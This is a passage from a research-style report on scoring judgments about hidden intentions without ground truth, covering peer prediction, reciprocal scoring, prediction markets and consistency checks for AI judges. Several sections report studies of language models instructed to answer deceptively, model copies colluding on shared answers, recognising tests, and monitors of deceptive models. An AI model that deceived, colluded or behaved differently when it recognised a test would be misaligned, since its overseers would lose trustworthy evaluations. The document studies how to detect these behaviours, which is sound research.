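They propose an experiment that would provide one. A person negotiates with an AI system, and the test concerns a single turn.

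1. The researchers write two possible messages. One gives up an item, and the other repeats the current offer with a reason.
2. Three predictors each record the probability that the person will accept. The first knows only the conversation, the second only which message the system will send, and the third knows both. Predictors that use the message make a forecast for each one.
3. A coin flip decides which message the system sends.
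4. The researchers record whether the person accepts in the next turn and calculate each predictor's Brier score.

The third predictor has to beat both of the others. Suppose the system makes the concession and the person accepts. If the first predictor had given this a 50% chance, the second 60% and the third 80%, their squared errors would be 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. If the third predictor beat the first on average over many people, that would show that knowing the message helps. If it also beat the second, that would show that the model had learned something from the conversation beyond how people usually respond to concessions.

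The experiment covers only the next reply, and a model that predicts replies well may still lead to poor decisions. In the study of the educational game, one change made the forecasts more accurate but led to a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

It also tests forecasts of responses rather than judgments about intentions. But responses to a well-chosen move can help distinguish intentions that otherwise lead to the same behavior. For example, State A may keep troops at State B's border whether it intends to attack or to coerce. If State B then offers the concessions State A wants, State A should withdraw its troops only if it intended to coerce.

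Researchers could extend the experiment by giving participants secret goals at random. Half might earn money for reaching an agreement and half for dragging out the talks. The researchers would then know each person's goal and could measure how often people with that goal accept each message. An evaluator of the border crisis has to assume these rates.

A government won't decide at random whether to offer State A a province, but a chatbot developer can randomize which questions the chatbot asks. When users ask how to open a locked car, for example, the chatbot could randomly choose a harmless question, asking either what model the car is or whether they have called roadside assistance. A model that judges the user's intentions could forecast the reply to each question, and the developer could score thousands of forecasts in a week. She would still have to assume how a thief would answer,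 unless she could find out some other way which users were thieves.

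## Can judgments be scored against other judgments?

Some judgments about intentions imply no event that anyone will ever observe, so an evaluator can't test them with forecasts, but she can still compare each judge with other judges. Proxy scoring grades a judgment against a stand-in for the truth, such as the judgments of better-informed peers. In that case, a judge scores well by predicting what the peers will say.

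Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such schemes. The simplest rewards two people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this idea in a computer game where pairs of players labelled pictures. Matching works for obvious answers, but it gives people a reason to leave out anything that only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably can't identify the species. An analyst with her own source inside State A's government would have the same reason to ignore what the source told her.

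### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores judges on how well their reports predict a colleague's report, not simply on whether the two match. The evaluator uses each judge's report to estimate how likely a colleague is to report the same thing, then scores that forecast against what the colleague does report.

Suppose two judges each read a different secret document about State A, and each document is either alarming or calm. Both judges start with a 30% probability that State A intends to attack. A document is alarming 80% of the time if State A intends to attack and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After reading an alarming document, a judge should put the probability that State A intends to attack at 63% (0.24 divided by 0.38) and the probability that her colleague's document is also alarming at 58%. After reading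 a calm document, she should put the probability that her colleague's is alarming at only 26%.

Each judge says only "alarming" or "calm". The evaluator converts "alarming" into a 58% forecast that the judge's colleague will also say "alarming", and "calm" into a 26% forecast, then calculates the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better. If a judge has read an alarming document and her colleague is honest, she can expect a score of 0.24 for telling the truth and 0.35 for saying "calm", so she does better by telling the truth.

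But if both judges say "calm" every time, whatever they have read, each scores 0.07, which is better than the 0.21 that honest judges would average. Neither judge can improve her score by changing only her own answers, which makes this what economists call an equilibrium. It is uninformative because the reports no longer depend on the documents.

People can find such patterns quickly. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues paid online workers to play many rounds of such a game. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less honest than people who got a flat fee. Lehmann adds that the test favoured the flat fee, because the game showed players what each combination would pay and honesty took no effort. Judges who have to read a hundred documents might not bother if their pay didn't depend on their answers.

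The evaluator also needs to know the 30%, 80% and 20% to do the conversion. For a real government, nobody does.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, is the best-known relative of peer prediction and doesn't require the evaluator to know those figures. Each judge gives her own answer and also predicts how many of the others will choose each answer. In the form that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use, a judge who gives answer k scores

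ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ is the share of judges who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of the judges' predictions of that share, and y is this judge's own prediction. The part before the plus sign rewards an answer that is more common than the judges predicted. The rest rewards an accurate prediction and is never above zero.

Suppose 40 of 100 judges answer that State A intends to attack, but every judge had predicted that 25 would. A judge who answered "attack" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47. A judge who answered "no attack" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22, even though most judges gave that answer.

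The method relies on people treating their own answer as a sample of one and so expecting others to share it, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains. A judge who believes there is an attack will expect the others to underestimate how many agree with her, so she expects her honest answer to score best. The proof assumes that the group of judges is large, that they start with the same beliefs, and that each expects the others to be honest.

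Few experiments have tested the formula itself. According to Lehmann, in most of them researchers told participants that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining why. This made people more honest, but it might have worked with any formula or with no formula at all.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to train a language model not to change its answers under pressure from users. They applied it to a group of responses from the same model to the same true-or-false question, rather than to responses from different judges. Training reduced the share of answers the model changed under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%, although the training used no correct answers. Such training might help when an analyst keeps insisting to a model that State A is only holding an exercise. But as Mytsyk and colleagues point out, the method draws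 out what the model believes, which may be wrong, so a model that mistakenly believes State A is holding an exercise would learn to keep giving that answer.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method that is much easier to explain. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast. A forecaster wins a larger prize when (f − m)² is smaller, where f is her forecast and m is the other team's median.

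They tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten forecasting questions on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Each group had a chance to win a $100 prize, but the terms differed between groups.

| Who could win the prize | Median error |
|---|---|
| Those closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
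| Anyone, by random draw | −0.34 |

People scored against the panel were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were clearly more accurate than the control group. On a broader measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people scored against real outcomes did slightly better (−0.61 versus −0.51, p = 0.03). Errors are measured relative to the control group's average, so more negative numbers are better.

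This is the best evidence that people will work as hard when scored against a proxy as when scored against the truth, but the proxy was unusually good. Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the judgments of 17 superforecasters, whom they may have assumed to be close to the truth, while the method is meant for predicting a group like themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when peers predict one another. It also concerned the price of oil, which nobody was trying to hide, so it doesn't test judgments about hidden intentions.

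In another study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government didn't adopt, so the agreement doesn't show that either team was right.

Karger and colleagues anticipated several ways the method could go wrong. In one of their examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too in order to match her answer. This solution assumes that everyone who does the work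 will reach the same answer.

An evaluator of AI judges could get a similar effect by mixing in cases whose answers she knows, such as models with planted goals, and scoring the judges on those. Lehmann notes that honesty remains the best strategy as long as there is some chance of a proper check. But the judges must not be able to tell which cases the evaluator can check, and recent models often recognise tests.

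A forecaster might also ignore something important because she doubts that the other team has found it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so anyone who has read it should use it. To prevent collusion, Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping the teams anonymous and comparing forecasters with randomly chosen members of several teams.

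These precautions are reasonable with people, but copies of an AI model can collude without communicating. In the word game described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro often matched its copy by working out which word the copy would pick as the obvious choice. Models trained to agree with one another might similarly settle on "coerce" for every border crisis.

### Scoring against someone who knows more

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, choose the stand-in for the truth more carefully. Their market works like this:

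1. Judges arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier probabilities and then states her own.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last judge's probability, r, becomes the reference for scoring the earlier reports.
4. The last few judges get a flat fee instead, since the reference judge knows too little that they don't.

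A report of q earns the negative cross-entropy between it and the reference:

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

Higher scores are better, and a report q scores highest when it equals the reference r. Against a reference of 0.4, a report of 0.3 scores 0.4 × ln 0.3 + 0.6 × ln 0.7, or about −0.696. A report of 0.4 scores about −0.673. Each judge receives their own score minus the previous judge's, so someone who moves the market from 0.3 to 0.4 earns 0.023. Judges who all repeat the same number earn nothing, which makes uninformative agreement less attractive than it was in the example with the two documents.

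To see why the reference judge should know more, suppose a judge believes there is a 30% chance that State A intends to attack. She expects the reference judge to have all her information plus an intercepted message. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the message will raise the reference judge's estimate to 75%, and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 15%. The weighted average of those estimates is 30%, so her best report is what she already believes.

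Honesty can lower a judge's score if the reference judge knows less than she does. Suppose a secret source has convinced her that the chance is 60%, but the reference judge hasn't heard from the source and will say 30%. She would score best by saying 30% too. In the market, the reference judge sees her report and can learn from it, so she may instead be tempted to exaggerate to move the reference judge's estimate toward her own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is still an equilibrium if enough other judges, each with new information, report between her and the last judge.

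Their proof assumes that all the judges reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs, and that their pieces of information are independent once the truth is fixed. For example, if State A does intend to attack, one judge having an alarming document must not make another judge more likely to have one. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market in practice.

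### When everyone is wrong

Suppose State A intends to attack, but all the judges except one, including the reference judge, put the chance at 10%. Those who say 10% each score −0.325, the best possible score against a reference of 0.1. The dissenter, who says 80%, scores −1.471. If the evaluator knew the truth and used the same formula with r = 1, the dissenter would score −0.22 and everyone else −2.30.

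No adjustment to the formula can prevent this, because its only input is the judges' answers. In September 1962, the drafters of the Cuba estimate would have agreed with one another, and John McCone, who disagreed with them, would probably have received the lowest score.

### Weak judges and deceptive models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models' written answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The answer it reads earns

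log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

An answer scores highly if it makes the other answers easier to predict. The idea is that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, while someone who can't solve it is less able to predict the right answer.

The researchers had three sizes of Llama 3.1 answer 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, with a small Mistral model as the expert. The larger Llama models tended to get higher scores. The overall correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50, but it varied widely.

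| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 in everything else. Judging what a government wants depends on history and interpretation, so it probably resembles the humanities more than physics, and in the humanities the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy.

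The scores were also much less reliable for single answers than for averages. In a test with other models, their correlation with whether an answer was correct never exceeded 0.19, and with the largest expert it was −0.16. Asking the same expert to grade the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues explain that such correlations are always low when an answer can only be right or wrong, but that doesn't explain the negative correlation.

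The results on deception are more encouraging. The researchers told some models to answer deceptively and checked whether honest answers scored higher. Models that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict most answers unaided, while a weak one depends on what it reads, so a misleading answer makes the weak expert's predictions more noticeably worse.

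This advantage varied with the models involved, with the honest version outscoring the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. It also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With the Mistral expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers generally still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

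Such scores can also be used to train models. After Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, training it on peer-prediction scores restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring was about a sixtieth of its size. But all these questions had known answers, and the deceptive models were giving bad answers to exam questions, not hiding aims of their own.

### AI judges make the same mistakes

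The proofs assume that judges have independent information, but AI judges often learn from similar data. Researchers measure the problem by comparing judges' errors on questions with known answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both used this formula.

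| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

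Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been unrelated. The "right" answer was the one most of 100 people chose, so the models may sometimes have been right. The result was similar when the judges chose the better of two explanations for some events, which is closer to judging intentions. On that task, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote. Weighting the votes more cleverly helped little.

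Most models can be wrong about a question that some of them answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Scoring the models by agreement would often have marked down the ones that were right.

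AI forecasters' errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure may overstate how similar the models' reasoning is, since any two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

Using models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

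Leading models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the small open models (about 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. This is a problem for proxy scoring, which needs peers that are both independent and well informed.

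Shared habits also undermine Karger's argument for large teams. If 50 AI judges searched so similarly that they did no better than two independent researchers, the chance that they would all miss the obscure article would be 81%, compared with 0.5% if they searched independently.

Letting judges talk to one another can make shared errors harder to spot. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of AI judges was wrong on 24 cases before discussion, but unanimously wrong on only eight of them. After three rounds of discussion, it was wrong on 22 cases and unanimous on all of them, so an evaluator who used disagreement as a warning sign would have caught none of the errors. This is a reason to collect AI judges' answers separately, but in a self-resolving market each judge sees all the earlier reports. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a version with two separate markets, each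 scored against the other. That would stop judges in one market from copying those in the other, but both markets could still make the same mistakes.

### What could a reference judge know?

A judge needs evidence that the judge under test lacks to serve as a better-informed reference. A larger model given the same satellite pictures may reason better about them, but it has no additional evidence about what State A's president wants.

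The judgment used as the standard might be made later. A judge who writes six months later has seen whether the troops left and what State B conceded, though several intentions may still fit those events. The standard might also be based on better access to evidence. If a developer suspects a model of deceiving users, a cheap monitor could judge the model from its replies alone, and an expensive investigation could then examine the model's written reasoning, internal activity and training history. The developer could score the monitor against the investigation's conclusions on a few cases and use the monitor for the rest. The investigation could still be wrong, but it would at least use evidence that the monitor didn't have.

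Concealment makes good reference judges harder to find, because someone who hides an aim tries to fool every observer. If State A books trains home for its troops and lets the booking leak, every judge who hears about it gets the same misleading evidence. Their errors will be correlated even if the judges have nothing else in common. A reference judge helps most if it has a source that State A doesn't control, and preferably doesn't know about.

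Even reviewers with excellent access may not agree on one reference judgment. An analyst who had said in 2002 that Saddam Hussein was bluffing about his weapons would have scored well against the conclusions of Charles Duelfer's group but badly against those of the CIA's reviewers.

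## Can contradictions reveal a bad judge?

Comparing judges with one another doesn't help when they all make the same mistake or when there is only one judge. An evaluator can still run a consistency check, which tests whether a judge's answers to logically related questions can all be right together. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that State A intends to attack and, in a separate session, a 55% chance that it does not. Those answers can't both be right, whatever State A intends.

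### A bet that cannot lose

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain when probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a judge will buy or sell bets at the probabilities she states. If she gives a 30% probability that State A intends to attack, she will buy or sell, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if State A has that intention. De Finetti proved that her probabilities obey the rules of probability if and only if nobody can guarantee a profit by combining such bets.

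The model in the example fails this test. A bettor can buy half a ticket on "State A intends to attack" for 0.15 and half a ticket on "State A does not intend to attack" for 0.275, spending 0.425 in total. Exactly one of the half-tickets will pay him 0.50, so he is certain to make 0.075. If the two probabilities had added up to more than 100%, he could have made a certain profit by selling tickets instead.

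In practice, nobody could settle a bet on what State A secretly wants, but the evaluator can still calculate the profit because it is the same whatever State A wants.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee, which they call the arbitrage profit:

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

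Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on that event, which is negative if he bets against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The sum is his profit in outcome j, and he picks the stakes that maximize his lowest profit across all outcomes. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. With stakes of ½ and ½, the bettor in the example makes ½(1 − 0.30) + ½(0 − 0.55) = 0.075 if State A intends to attack, and ½(0 − 0.30) + ½(1 − 0.55) = 0.075 if it doesn't.

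The same number also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. To make them add up to 100%, at least one has to move by at least 7.5 percentage points, for example to 37.5% and 62.5%. The best probabilities anyone could give on the evidence would be consistent, so at least one of the model's answers must be at least 7.5 points away from them. This gives the evaluator a minimum for the model's error without an answer key, but not a maximum. If the right probability of an attack is 90%, a model that answers 30% and 70% is consistent but 60 points off.

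### Six kinds of check

The table gives an example of each kind for State A. The evaluator asks each question in a separate session, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

| Check | Questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Does State A intend to attack? Is it false that State A intends to attack? | The answers add up to 100% |
| Conjunction | Does State A intend to attack? Does it intend to attack and keep the land it takes? | The second answer is no higher than the first |
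| Conditional probability | Does State A intend to attack? If so, will it move its field hospitals? Does it intend to attack, and will it move them? | The first answer times the second equals the third |
| Paraphrase | Does State A intend to attack State B? Is State A planning an attack on State B? | The answers are equal |
| Irrelevant detail | Does State A intend to attack? (With and without a remark about the analyst's coffee) | The answers are equal |
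| Updating | Does State A intend to attack? (Before and after news that the hospitals have moved) | The change follows Bayes' rule |

Questions about intentions need careful wording, or an evaluator will mistake consistent answers for contradictions. "State A intends *not* to attack" is not the negation of "State A intends to attack", because a president who hasn't decided intends neither. A model that gives those two statements probabilities of 30% and 55%, respectively, may be consistent, with the remaining 15% covering indecision. Attack and coercion can also overlap if State A means to carry out its threat.

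She should also keep the model in one role, because probabilities given in different roles may not need to agree (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). For instance, a chatbot playing a foreign president could reasonably give a different estimate from the same model working as an analyst.

### Chess, world records and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for ways to find mistakes in models that may be better than any human evaluator. They began with Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess at a superhuman level, so people can't say whether it has evaluated a position correctly. But if a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who should win. The researchers made these changes to 200,000 such positions. In about one in a thousand, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale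 from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

A contradiction proves that a judge has made a mistake, but not that it is a bad judge. The chess engine Leela, for example, sometimes contradicts itself but still plays better than any person.

Language models from 2023 contradicted themselves much more often. The probabilities they gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 points in 11% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's in 53%. Both models also predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 make bail decisions, it refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. The researchers could tell something was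 wrong without knowing which suspects would reoffend.

People contradict themselves too. The British analysts who judged which tribe a detainee belonged to gave probabilities that added up to more than 150%.

Finding a contradiction doesn't reveal which answer is wrong. In the border example, the 30% probability of an attack may be right, in which case the other answer should have been 70%. Or the 55% may be right, in which case the probability of an attack should have been 45%, or both answers may be wrong. If State B's government would call up its reserves at 40%, it still doesn't know whether to do so.

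### Are consistent models more accurate?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight language models. They used questions with known answers, so they could see whether forecasters that contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores. The table shows some of the correlations between inconsistency and Brier score, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly.

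| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional-probability check did best on the market questions. On the news questions, only a longer version that links three events did better (0.75). The negation check is the easiest to run, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate.

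The last row makes the other results less impressive. MMLU contains no forecasts, yet a model's score on it predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as all ten checks together. Much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may reflect that more capable models are better at both, as Paleka and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also tested only a few forecasters.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed the models the stock's past 60 daily returns and asked 14 separate questions about the next day's return, such as whether it would fall within a certain range. The average arbitrage profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make Mistral's 14 answers consistent, at least one would typically have to change by about 20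 points.

The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models more clearly. On the same questions, the difference in arbitrage profit was statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the difference in Brier score was significant for only 32. This makes consistency checks attractive to an evaluator with few cases, though they don't measure accuracy directly.

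Arithmetic guarantees some of the agreement. If the model that said 30% and 55% had said 37.5% and 62.5%, the sum of its two Brier scores would have been 0.011 lower, whether or not State A intended to attack. An inconsistent forecaster always loses some accuracy in this way. But the correction is guaranteed to improve only the total. If State A doesn't intend to attack, the score for the attack question alone gets worse, rising from 0.09 to 0.14.

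These correlations all come from questions that resolved, and they may not hold for questions that never will. But the measure can be calculated without knowing the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and found an average arbitrage profit of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times GPT-OSS-120B's figure for next-day returns.

### Coffee and phone batteries

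Irrelevant remarks can make a consistent model much less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B, saying, for example, that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased the arbitrage profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one saying the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

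Such a note could do this by pulling every answer towards 70%. That would raise the probabilities of both an event and its opposite, which could then add up to as much as 140%. The note could be a good reason to change the forecasts, since an optimistic investor might know something about the stock, but it is not a reason to give forecasts that contradict each other. An analyst who tells a model that she is worried about State A might have a similar effect on its answers, though nobody has tested this on questions about intentions.

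Relevant information also made the model less consistent. Naming the company reduced its consistency, and adding a news headline reduced it further. Questions that linked two stocks or several days lowered consistency too. This is discouraging for intention judgments, which usually depend on a lot of news and many connected questions.

Chance explains little of the inconsistency, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. An evaluator who wants usable probabilities should therefore ask the questions together, but one who wants to test the judge should ask them separately, because a model that sees all the questions can make its probabilities consistent without understanding the subject any better.

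### Changing one's mind

A judge that follows a crisis also has to revise its estimates consistently. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that State A intends to attack, a 41% chance that it will move its field hospitals, and an 80% chance that it will move them if it intends to attack. If new evidence shows that the hospitals have moved, the model should raise the probability that State A intends to attack to 59% (0.3 × 0.8 divided by 0.41). A revised estimate of 40% would contradict its earlier answers.

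*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the belief updates of models from five families with the updates that Bayes' rule required. The correlation was higher for larger and more capable models. But correlation ignores the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score, so this measure could miss the excessive caution that Karvetski and Mandel found in people.

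Models may also get worse at updating as a conversation goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games where players don't have all the information. In the early rounds, the models updated approximately as Bayes' rule requires, though the beliefs researchers read from their internal activity followed the rule more closely than the beliefs they stated. Over long interactions, the models' updates followed the rule less closely. An analyst who has discussed a crisis with the same chatbot for weeks might do better to ask the question in a new conversation.

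Another test of updating doesn't require conditional probabilities. If a judge expects to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today, so her current estimate should not predict whether her next one will be higher or lower. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by fitting a straight line to a model's starting estimates and the changes that follow. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, whatever the model reads. The analysts who took both Iraq's secrecy and its attempts at openness as signs of hidden weapons would probably have scored badly.

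A judge who never changes her mind also gets a perfect result on this test, because every change is zero and so the slope is zero.

### From motives to actions and back

In the check closest to judging intentions, a judge predicts what someone will do from what they want and believe, and also works out what they want and believe from what they do. If the judge has a single picture of how people behave, its answers to the two tasks should be consistent. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*.

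In the story, John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. John likes at least one of the fruits, and he may be wrong about what is in the containers. The test has three steps.

1. The researchers asked the model where John would go, for every combination of what he likes, what he believes and what the containers hold.
2. They used Bayes' rule to turn those predictions round and calculate what the model *should* conclude when it learns where John went.
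3. They told the model where he went, asked what he wanted or believed, and compared its answers with the calculated ones.

Suppose John thinks the apples are in the box and the oranges are in the basket. The model predicts that he will go to the box 90% of the time if he likes only apples and 20% of the time if he likes only oranges. If both are equally likely and he goes to the box, the model should assign an 82% probability to his liking only apples (0.9 divided by 1.1). If it assigns 50%, its answer doesn't follow from its own predictions about John's behavior.

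GPT-4o's conclusions in the fruit story did not correlate positively with the calculated ones. In a second story with the same logical structure, about a man choosing between two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for what he wanted but only 0.03 for what he believed.

The researchers also tried an easier test. They gave the model its own conclusion and checked whether it then predicted the action the man had taken. In the film story it did so 81–89% of the time. But there were only two possible actions, and many motives could lead to each, so the model could often pass without a coherent picture of the man.

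The experiment doesn't show how well current models would do. Its method is more useful than its result, because an evaluator can apply it without knowing what John really wants. She also doesn't need to know how often people with a given intention act in a given way, as she does with forecasts derived from intentions, where she needs to know how often attackers really move their hospitals. Here the model supplies those figures itself, and she checks only whether its conclusions are consistent with them. She should also ask for its starting probabilities, because the same walk should lead to a different conclusion if the model began with a high probability that almost anyone likes apples.

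However, a model can pass with a completely mistaken view of people. Muchovej and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to recognise a coherent understanding of minds even if it wasn't human. A model that expected John to fetch the fruit he dislikes would pass, as long as it also concluded from seeing him fetch apples that he dislikes them. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the father playing draughts, reversing both the goal and the way of pursuing it leaves everything consistent.

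### Training the contradictions away

Developers can use an inconsistency measure to train a model as well as to test it. Andrews proposes adding the arbitrage profit to training as a penalty, which would not require knowing the correct answers. This is more thorough than a list of separate checks because, by de Finetti's theorem, a set of answers with zero arbitrage profit violates none of the rules of probability. Andrews warns that a consistent model could still have terrible beliefs, and offers the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

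Earlier attempts to make models more consistent had mixed results. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Large negation errors fell from 11% of pairs to 3%, but large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used to adjust it, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

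Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency somewhat. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall, although its answers to negated questions became less consistent.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that consistency and accuracy are separate qualities. In its election example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These estimates contradict each other, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the right figures were 40% and 30%, the change makes the first estimate wrong when it had been correct.

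Their solution was to look at the reasons behind each forecast. For every question, they generated related questions and had GPT-5.1 answer each one separately using web searches. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revise the numbers. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency and discouraged large changes. The table compares this method with some alternatives, and a larger reduction is better.

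| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in probabilities that should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to remove every contradiction | +4.0% | −100% |

Rewarding consistency made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the written reasoning. When GPT-5.1 only had to make the numbers agree, it did so completely, but its forecasts got worse.

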